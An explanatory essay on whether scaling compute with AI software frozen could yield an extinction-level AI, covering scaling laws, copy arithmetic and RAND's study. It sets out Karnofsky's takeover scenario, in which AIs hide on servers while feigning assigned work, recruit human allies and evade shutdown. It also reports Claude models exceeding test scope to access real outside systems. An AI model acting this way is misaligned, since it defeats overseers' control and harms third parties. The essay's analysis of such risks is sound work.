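# Could hardware scaling alone, with AI software frozen, produce an extinction-level AI?

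## What does it mean to scale a model while its software stands still?

The software freeze is a thought experiment in AI forecasting. A forecaster assumes that the design and training methods of today's large language models stay fixed while the supply of computing hardware keeps growing, and asks whether this could ever produce an extinction-level AI. Such an AI is a system, or a population of copies of one system, that is able to cause human extinction, either by its own action or when someone uses it to do so. "Today" means December 2026, so the frozen methods are those behind current coding agents and reasoning models, and they are much better than the methods behind the first ChatGPT.

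Hardly anyone expects such a freeze. Forecasters ask about it to separate the effects of hardware and software, which normally improve together. Laboratories buy more chips every year and also find better ways of using them, so when a new model is stronger than the last, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The answer matters because it determines whether an extinction-level AI could be built from today's software with enough money, factories and electricity, or would require ideas that nobody has had yet.

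The question took its usual form around 2020. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model started with an estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative AI (one whose effects are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution) using only what was known then. The forecast then accounted for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and new ideas. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could have built with the ideas of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster. Kokotajlo thought that most disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive came down to whether a large but not absurd amount of extra computation alone would be enough to produce it.

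### How a language model is made

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through two alternating kinds of layer. An attention layer compares each token with the ones before it and brings in information from those that are relevant. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from the first layer to the last. This overall design is called the architecture. The thought experiment depends on engineers being able to make a transformer deeper or wider without changing its architecture.

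Training has two main stages, and pretraining comes first. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer starts with random weights, takes a sequence of text, and has the network assign a probability to each next token. The training code measures how far the prediction was from the real text and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

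The measure of error is the loss. If the network gave the true next token a probability of one half, the penalty is one bit; if it gave it one eighth, three bits. Pretraining loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(next token | all tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. The loss is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text when the model is used to compress it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the core of modern AI in these terms, as training a compressor on a very large body of data. Many writers call the loss log-perplexity. Developers measure it on text held out of the training data. OpenAI recently published such figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the test text was a fixed set drawn from the company's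 own codebase.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn at this stage. It also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

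After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Generating each new token takes inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. An operator with more hardware can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or run more copies at once.

### Compute, capability and the split between hardware and software

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, a single operation. The research group Epoch AI, in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, notes that it is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant is about six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text thus costs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters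 for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

Real training runs are about this size. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed at or below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier of ability. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays the company's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. Better models, then, do not always need more compute, so something other than compute has been improving.

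Software progress is any change in algorithms, data or training methods that gives more capability for the same compute. Examples in a newsletter from Epoch AI include the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. People often call this algorithmic progress, but the newsletter describes that label as a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

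The relation is easiest to see on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a factor of ten (an order of magnitude), and capability on the vertical axis. Capability has to be a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many tests into one scale, so that models which never took the same test can be compared. When models of several sizes are trained with the same methods, their points form a rising line. If the vertical axis shows loss instead, the line falls, regularly enough that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. The basic finding, as Weng puts it in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), is that loss drops predictably as model size, data and compute go up.

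Better software moves the capability line to the left, so reaching the same capability takes less compute. The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain score took 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods and takes 10^25 with this year's, a gain of 10. A laboratory that uses 10^26 FLOP with this year's methods gets a model that would have taken 10^27 with last year's. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain, is 10^27 FLOP with last year as the reference. Under a software freeze the gain stays at 1, so the laboratory can move further up the line only by using more training compute.

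The old and new lines may not be parallel, as Epoch AI's newsletter stresses. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so a single figure for how much software has improved makes sense only at a stated amount of compute. The newsletter also singles out distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can cut the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability many times over, which looks like a large shift to the left, but it gives a frontier laboratory no way to surpass its own best model. Partly for these reasons, estimates of the yearly gain vary enormously, though most are several-fold.

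### Four readings of "fixed"

"Keep the software fixed" can mean at least four things, and whether someone answers yes or no may well depend on which meaning they use.

(a) *Frozen weights.* Nobody trains new models, and new hardware goes into running the models of December 2026 for longer, faster and in greater numbers. Since software costs almost nothing to copy, the number of running models can grow as quickly as factories can make chips. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough estimate, which it labels speculative, for AIs already about as good as top human researchers. A tenfold rise in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, run them 1.25 times as fast, and improve their quality by as much as going from the 1,000th best person in a profession to the 50th. With frozen weights, that improvement in quality is missing, except so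 far as longer reasoning can make up for it. The result is a very large number of today's models, and whether they would be dangerous together is a separate question from whether a much bigger model would be.

(b) *Frozen architecture.* The transformer stays, while data and training methods keep improving. This is not a software freeze, though people who say that "today's architecture" will or will not be enough often have something like it in mind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Better model recipes, which included the optimiser and various settings as well as the architecture, cut it by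 a factor of 3.7. The two effects hardly interacted, so freezing the model recipe in 2019 and improving only the data would have kept most of the gain. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a current large run, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models.

RL is a stronger example of the same point, since reasoning models arrived with the transformer still in place. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how low pretraining loss may go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) replied that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for improved post-training (everything after pretraining, chiefly RL) to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The paper judges this plausible but offers no experiment to support it. Still, a software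 freeze that leaves this outcome possible does not restrict much.

(c) *Frozen recipe.* This is the main reading of the question, and the one "software freeze" refers to when unqualified. The whole training recipe stays fixed: architecture, optimiser, data preparation, RL method and settings. Developers may change only the size of the model, the quantity of data, the number of training steps and the amount of compute used to run the trained model. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on why large training runs succeed or fail, compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and the length of training to the exposure time. A frozen recipe allows a wider aperture and a longer exposure but keeps the telescope's design the same. If parameters and tokens grow in step, a trillion times more compute means a million times more of each.

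Even here, "fixed" needs some interpretation. The learning rate (how far the weights move at each adjustment) and the batch size (how much text goes into each one) have to change as a model grows, so we should hold constant the rule for choosing them rather than their values. Training data are harder to hold fixed, because laboratories now use models to write part of the training text for later models. If a larger model is used in the same procedure, the text will probably get better without anyone having a new idea. It seems fair to allow this, since the improvement comes from hardware, but a strict reader could object.

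Kokotajlo's thought experiment freezes knowledge as of 2020 but not the recipe, so people can build whatever they like from what was then known. One imagined project trains a single agent on all 30,000 games in an online store, and another reruns evolution in a simulated world until something intelligent emerges. Both would require new recipes, even if the underlying ideas were old. Someone could therefore agree with Kokotajlo that a trillionfold increase in compute would very likely have been enough and still doubt that a bigger version of one existing model would be.

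(d) *Frozen engineering.* On the strictest reading, even the work that allows larger clusters of chips to function has to stop. Whether that work is hardware or software partly depends on how one counts it. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and the figure drops to 40% until clever programming restores it to 60%. This could be counted as a 1.5-fold software gain, but Byrnes prefers to count it as more compute, because from the outside the company has grown at constant efficiency, and counting it as both would be double counting.

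If such programming had to stop, a cluster a thousand times larger would probably waste most of its capacity or fail to finish a training run. The answer to the extinction question would then be close to no, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Kokotajlo avoids this problem by assuming a trillion times more memory and bandwidth along with the extra speed. A frozen recipe is likewise most useful as a test if engineers may rewrite the code that spreads the calculation over more chips, provided the calculation itself does not change.

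Some repairs, however, do change the model's calculation. In a large transformer, the scores inside the attention layers can grow until they overflow the number format and disrupt training. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to normalise two of the quantities that go into those scores. This barely affects a small model's loss but is vital for a large model. Patel and Han think the main value of model research in general has been in making larger amounts of compute usable at all, more than in saving compute. Today's recipe contains the repairs that models have needed up to today's sizes. A model a thousand times larger may need another, which a frozen recipe, read strictly, would rule out.

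## What would an AI have to be able to do to threaten extinction?

Extinction means that nobody is left. That is much harder to cause than the collapse of civilisation or the death of most people, and a bigger computer might enable an AI to cause those lesser disasters long before it could cause extinction. The definition also concerns only what the AI is able to do, not whether it would try or whether anyone would ask it to.

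In 2025, RAND, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI attack using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate could succeed, not whether an AI would ever attempt one.

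The bar for extinction was high because the team judged that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. With about 8.2 billion people alive, leaving only 4,000 would mean killing all but one in two million. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, about 200 times as many.

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team thought that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease looked a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that an AI could arrange for rapid worldwide spread, but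 it would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The team judged ordinary global warming insufficient because people could move towards the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to organise industrial-scale production of these gases while evading international monitoring.

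None of this could happen by accident, and all of it would be immensely hard to do. The team listed four things that an AI would need. It would have to have extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human support, because causing extinction would take further action after society had started to collapse. The team thought an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but they found it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

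Much of the study rests on physical quantities, such as numbers of warheads and tonnes of gas, which are more certain than most of the evidence in this debate. But it covers only three known means, and a much more capable system might find others. The study is therefore better at showing what today's weapons could do than at setting an upper limit on what such a system could do.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, raises a different objection. An AI that had taken lasting control of the world could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. On this view, the ability that matters is gaining and keeping control, and the killing could take centuries. This seems right, since extinction need not be quick. With that much time, RAND's problem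 of isolated communities becomes much easier for the AI to solve. But the argument applies only if the AI already has permanent control over every government and army, which would itself be an extraordinary achievement.

### People using an AI, and AIs acting against people

AI could contribute to extinction either as a tool that somebody uses or by acting against people on its own. These two routes require different abilities, and extra hardware would help with them differently.

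A person who misuses an AI already has the objective and may have money, premises and accomplices, but usually lacks expertise. The AI has to be good enough to supply that expertise, and one copy may be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

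The company came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, quotes from an exercise in which participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and was a poor judge of which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision but doubts that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

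Even CB-2 falls far short of extinction. A new weapon might kill few people or many, and RAND's disease scenario needed several pathogens, worldwide delivery and some way of reaching the people who hid. A human group that wanted to kill everyone would also have trouble with the fourth requirement, since its own members would be dying before the work was finished. Misuse therefore seems more likely to end in a catastrophe with survivors, unless the AI could also carry on alone. The risk of misuse depends on who can use an AI as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

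When AIs act against people, they have to do more, because they must supply everything themselves, including the objective. The usual argument that they could succeed assumes they have superhuman abilities. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", able to out-plan any human opponent and invent decisive weapons. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could succeed without such powers.

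### Defeat by numbers

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more. He assumes for the sake of argument that they work together against humanity, and asks what would happen. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has the computers to train the first such system can immediately run a vast number of copies.

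Karnofsky used figures from Cotra's forecasting work, in which the system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent more computers. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, but a software freeze rules that out unless the AIs themselves end the freeze.

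Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it. They could recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers, or hide on a company's machines while appearing to do their assigned work. They could then use a site safe from shutdown to make money, develop weapons and build robots. Restricting the number of AIs might not help much either, because a single escaped AI could copy itself and grow in a world full of computers for rent.

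Karnofsky thinks the AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. We would be right to worry if a very large and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet alone. Warning signs might also come too late, as they often have in civil wars and revolutions, where people stay quiet until they see a chance of winning and then fight openly.

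The objection about a balance of power is harder to dismiss. If many companies and governments have AIs, some of those AIs could defend people against the others. Karnofsky answers that this is no help if the AIs side with one another, since humans would then face their combined strength. That is true, but the argument assumed from the start that the AIs would side with one another. Copies of one model have identical weights and might well share the same aims, which would make cooperation easier. They would also share blind spots, so a trick or a defence that worked against one copy would probably work against all of them.

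Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if it is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so defeat is a lower bar than extinction. Getting from defeat to extinction takes a further argument, such as the Existential Risk Observatory's about unlimited time. Karnofsky's argument also depends heavily on the premise that the AIs have human-level ability. Some tasks depend on one good decision and can't be divided up, so three hundred million copies of a competent scientist could do things that as many copies of a careless one could not. More hardware provides more copies, but it is much less clear whether it also provides the competence.

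### The arithmetic of copies

The number of copies follows from two rules of thumb. When a model with N parameters generates a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training on a token requires the same calculation and then a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so training takes about 6N operations per token. For a model trained on D tokens:

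training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × N

tokens that the training compute could generate ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D

A laboratory that has trained a model on D tokens can use the same amount of compute to generate three times as many, whatever the model's size. This is also true of models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

Suppose D is 3 × 10^14, ten times the 30 trillion tokens of the earlier example, and one working copy produces 10 tokens a second. The training compute could generate 9 × 10^14 tokens, which would take one copy 9 × 10^13 seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so that is roughly 3 million copy-years of work. If the training run had lasted three months, the same chips could run more than 11 million copies at once.

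| Tokens used in training | Tokens the same compute could generate | Copy-years at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 | about 285,000 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^14 | about 3 million |
| 3.3 × 10^16 | 10^17 | about 300 million |

The last row corresponds to Karnofsky's figures. At 10 tokens a second, 10^14 FLOP per second implies a model with 5 trillion parameters, and training it with 10^30 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^16 tokens. The figure of 300 million copies thus depends on having over a thousand times as much training data as in the earlier example, and with less data the number of copies falls proportionally.

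These are rough upper figures for pretraining compute. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, and long documents add computation that the rule of 2N leaves out. However, reinforcement learning adds to the compute that a laboratory must have, and if it doubled the total, the number of copies would double too. A copy-year also differs from a year of a person's work. A copy can run continuously, for more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, but an hour of its output may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task.

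Model size cancels out when a model is compared with its own training run, but it affects how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many operations for every token, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies. More hardware can therefore go toward more copies or a larger model, and the split depends on what "fixed" means. With frozen weights, a thousand times more hardware runs a thousand times more copies of the same model. With a frozen recipe, and with parameters and training tokens growing in step, a thousand times more training compute produces a model about 32 times larger. A thousand times more chips can then run only about 32 times as many copies, though each copy should be better.

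### Transformative and extinction-level are different thresholds

Forecasts of how much compute is needed mostly concern transformative AI, which is defined by the size of its effects on the world, whereas extinction-level AI is defined by its ability to cause human extinction. Karnofsky's example meets both definitions, or comes close, because a system that can do all remote work would remake the economy and provide the population of copies. But an AI could meet one definition without the other. Systems that automated most office work and much of science under close human direction might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be unable to act for long without people or to overcome resistance. A specialised system for designing pathogens could in principle be extremely dangerous while leaving the economy largely unchanged.

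The extinction threshold also depends on the state of the world, so no fixed test score can mark it. Good pandemic surveillance and secure computers raise the threshold, while large numbers of robots and automated factories lower it by giving an AI machines to control and a way to manage without human workers. Vermeer therefore recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would reduce the danger whether or not AI was its source.

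A compute estimate for transformative AI is thus only an indirect guide to the extinction question. For AIs acting on their own, the threshold for extinction is probably higher than that for transformative AI, because they would need broad competence, physical control and the ability to survive opposition. For misuse, it is less certain which threshold is higher.

### Where models stood in late 2026

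Models had made a start on RAND's second requirement, control of physical systems, because they could break into real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Breaking into a computer is far from controlling a missile system or running a chemical plant against its owners' wishes.

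In a separate test, the British government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it was asked only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This shows that a model with an ordinary task can affect outsiders in ways that nobody authorised, though that is far from having extinction as an objective. After the year's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

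Mythos 5's clearest weakness was sustained, independent work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But METR (2026) also saw it misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research, and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The software tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

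METR followed this in November with a wider set of tests on public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Ability at tasks whose results a computer can check was still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An attempt to cause human extinction would depend heavily on this sort of judgement. The AI would have no automatic checker and would wait a long time to learn whether a step had worked. To manage without people, it would also have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories it depended on, and no model was close to doing so.

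Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made the most direct outside assessment of the risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to say that misalignment in its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only the company's internal risk report.

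Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Insofar as models are safe because they are not yet capable enough, they stay safe only while their capabilities remain limited. This matters for the software freeze because developers build larger models to overcome those limits. The report lists as one limitation that the relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

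## What do scaling laws predict if only compute grows?

If the training recipe stays fixed, researchers can forecast a larger model's pretraining loss better than its other properties, by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. The best-known curve predicts that a trillion times more compute would remove about 99% of the loss that scaling can remove. Newer curves predict that more of that loss would remain, and nobody has tested any of these curves over close to that large an increase in compute.

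### Measuring the curve

To measure a scaling law, a team trains many models with the same recipe, varying only their size and the amount of training text. It then records each model's final loss on held-out text and fits a formula relating loss to model size and amount of training text.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes how a laboratory does this today. The engineers specify each model in the series by a single number, its count of layers. The width of the residual stream is always 256/3 times that number, and the other dimensions follow from similar rules. The smallest model has 12 layers and uses 365 million parameters for each token, while the largest has 78 layers and uses 35.6 billion. This is close to a frozen recipe in practice, since one dial makes the whole design bigger. The engineers then fit the formula

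L = A × C^(−α) + E

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which stays however large C becomes. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks.

The method became standard after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by the same factor. With compute spent in the best way, they found

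L ∝ C^(−0.050)

so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The network's shape hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the loss moved by only a few percent. That encouraged the view that a transformer mostly needed to be bigger. The formula contained no irreducible loss, and the researchers saw no flattening at the top of their range, but they noted that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

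### Larger models or more text

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest dense transformer had 530 billion parameters, but most of the big models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

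Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large used up the budget before training on enough text, so the loss at each budget was lowest at a size in between. This best size grew in a regular way with the budget, which implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times as much compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

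They also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28

The losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from its finite training.

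Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the advice. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 work partly to its learning-rate schedule, which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run, and partly to the very small size of most of its models. Later researchers also traced the disagreement to differences in how the two teams counted parameters and tuned the optimiser. The newer advice has held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds when the inputs are changed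 substantially.

The constants did less well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the published formula fitted these points badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the data term by around 13%. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. This explained some implausibly small error margins, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The corrected formula is

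L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the other two analyses from 2022.

For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.974 nats. For Gopher it gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or 2.000. Gopher has a smaller penalty for model size but a much larger one for too little training data.

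### What a trillion times more compute removes

The same formula shows how much a frozen recipe gains from compute alone. The developer wants the lowest loss for a given C = 6ND. At the best split, a slightly larger model trained on slightly less text does exactly as well, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion and shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require a × α = (1 − a) × β. Solving for a gives

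a = β/(α + β) = 0.3658/0.7136 ≈ 0.51

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

Since 10^(−0.178) is about 0.66, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. The original constants, unrounded, give an exponent of 0.155, so each tenfold increase removes 30%. The table applies both exponents to larger increases. Its last column uses the 2020 law, which has no irreducible term, so that column covers the total loss.

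| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left, Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss left, Hoffmann and colleagues | Whole loss left, Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 44% | 49% | 79% |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 3.7% | 5.8% | 40% |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 0.7% | 1.4% | 25% |

These large percentages apply to a small quantity, the reducible part of the loss. Under the corrected formula, the optimal model for 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a large training run today, has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 16 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 1.880 nats, of which only 0.063 is reducible, so scaling the 2022 recipe from there to infinite compute would lower the loss by just over 3%. With the original constants, the reducible part is 0.101 nats, about 60% more, even though the two fits use largely the same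 experiments.

Today's training recipes are better than Chinchilla's, and their curves will have different constants. The percentages in the table depend only on the exponents, so they carry over if the exponents are similar. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) provides some evidence that they can be. It fitted the same type of formula to 117 models trained on program code. Its exponents, 0.4853 for model size and 0.2983 for data, combine to 0.185, so each tenfold increase in compute again removes about a third of the reducible loss. The best split of compute differs from Chinchilla's, however, with data growing considerably faster than model size.

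Developers also deliberately train smaller models on more data than the best split calls for, because smaller models take less compute to run. Microsoft AI usually trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 100 to 200 in most of its tests of new designs. This raises the loss somewhat at a given amount of compute but has little effect on how fast the loss falls as compute grows. If the ratio stays fixed, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and with the corrected constants the two penalties shrink in proportion to C^−0.174 and C^−0.183.

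### Reliable progress or diminishing returns?

People who accept the same curve disagree about whether it is encouraging, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it mostly isn't. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) sets out his argument, starting from the exponent of 0.050 in the 2020 law. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists usually consider a method intractable even when its compute requirements grow much less steeply than this.

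Ord adds that the usual graphs make this hard to see, because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. The compute axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the loss axis covers about half of one. The improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute, and people in most fields would expect a noticeable difference from 70 times more resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the loss a second time would take another millionfold increase in compute. Under the 2020 law, the trillionfold increase in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would therefore halve the loss twice.

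Ord thinks the same graphs impressed the people building these systems because they saw how much room there was to spend more. The largest experiments of the time were cheap compared with what a big company could afford, and a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth an enormous amount. The curve was also smooth, so a company could estimate what it would get before it paid. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". A model's usefulness could also grow much faster than its accuracy, in which case a poor return in nats might still be profitable.

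The factor of a million holds only if all of the loss can be removed. If text has an irreducible loss of around 1.8 nats, no amount of compute will halve a loss of 1.88. Only the reducible part can be halved, and by the corrected 2024 formula that takes about 49 times more compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit makes the fitted exponent much too small, which helps to explain why the 2020 exponent is 0.050 and the later one is 0.178.

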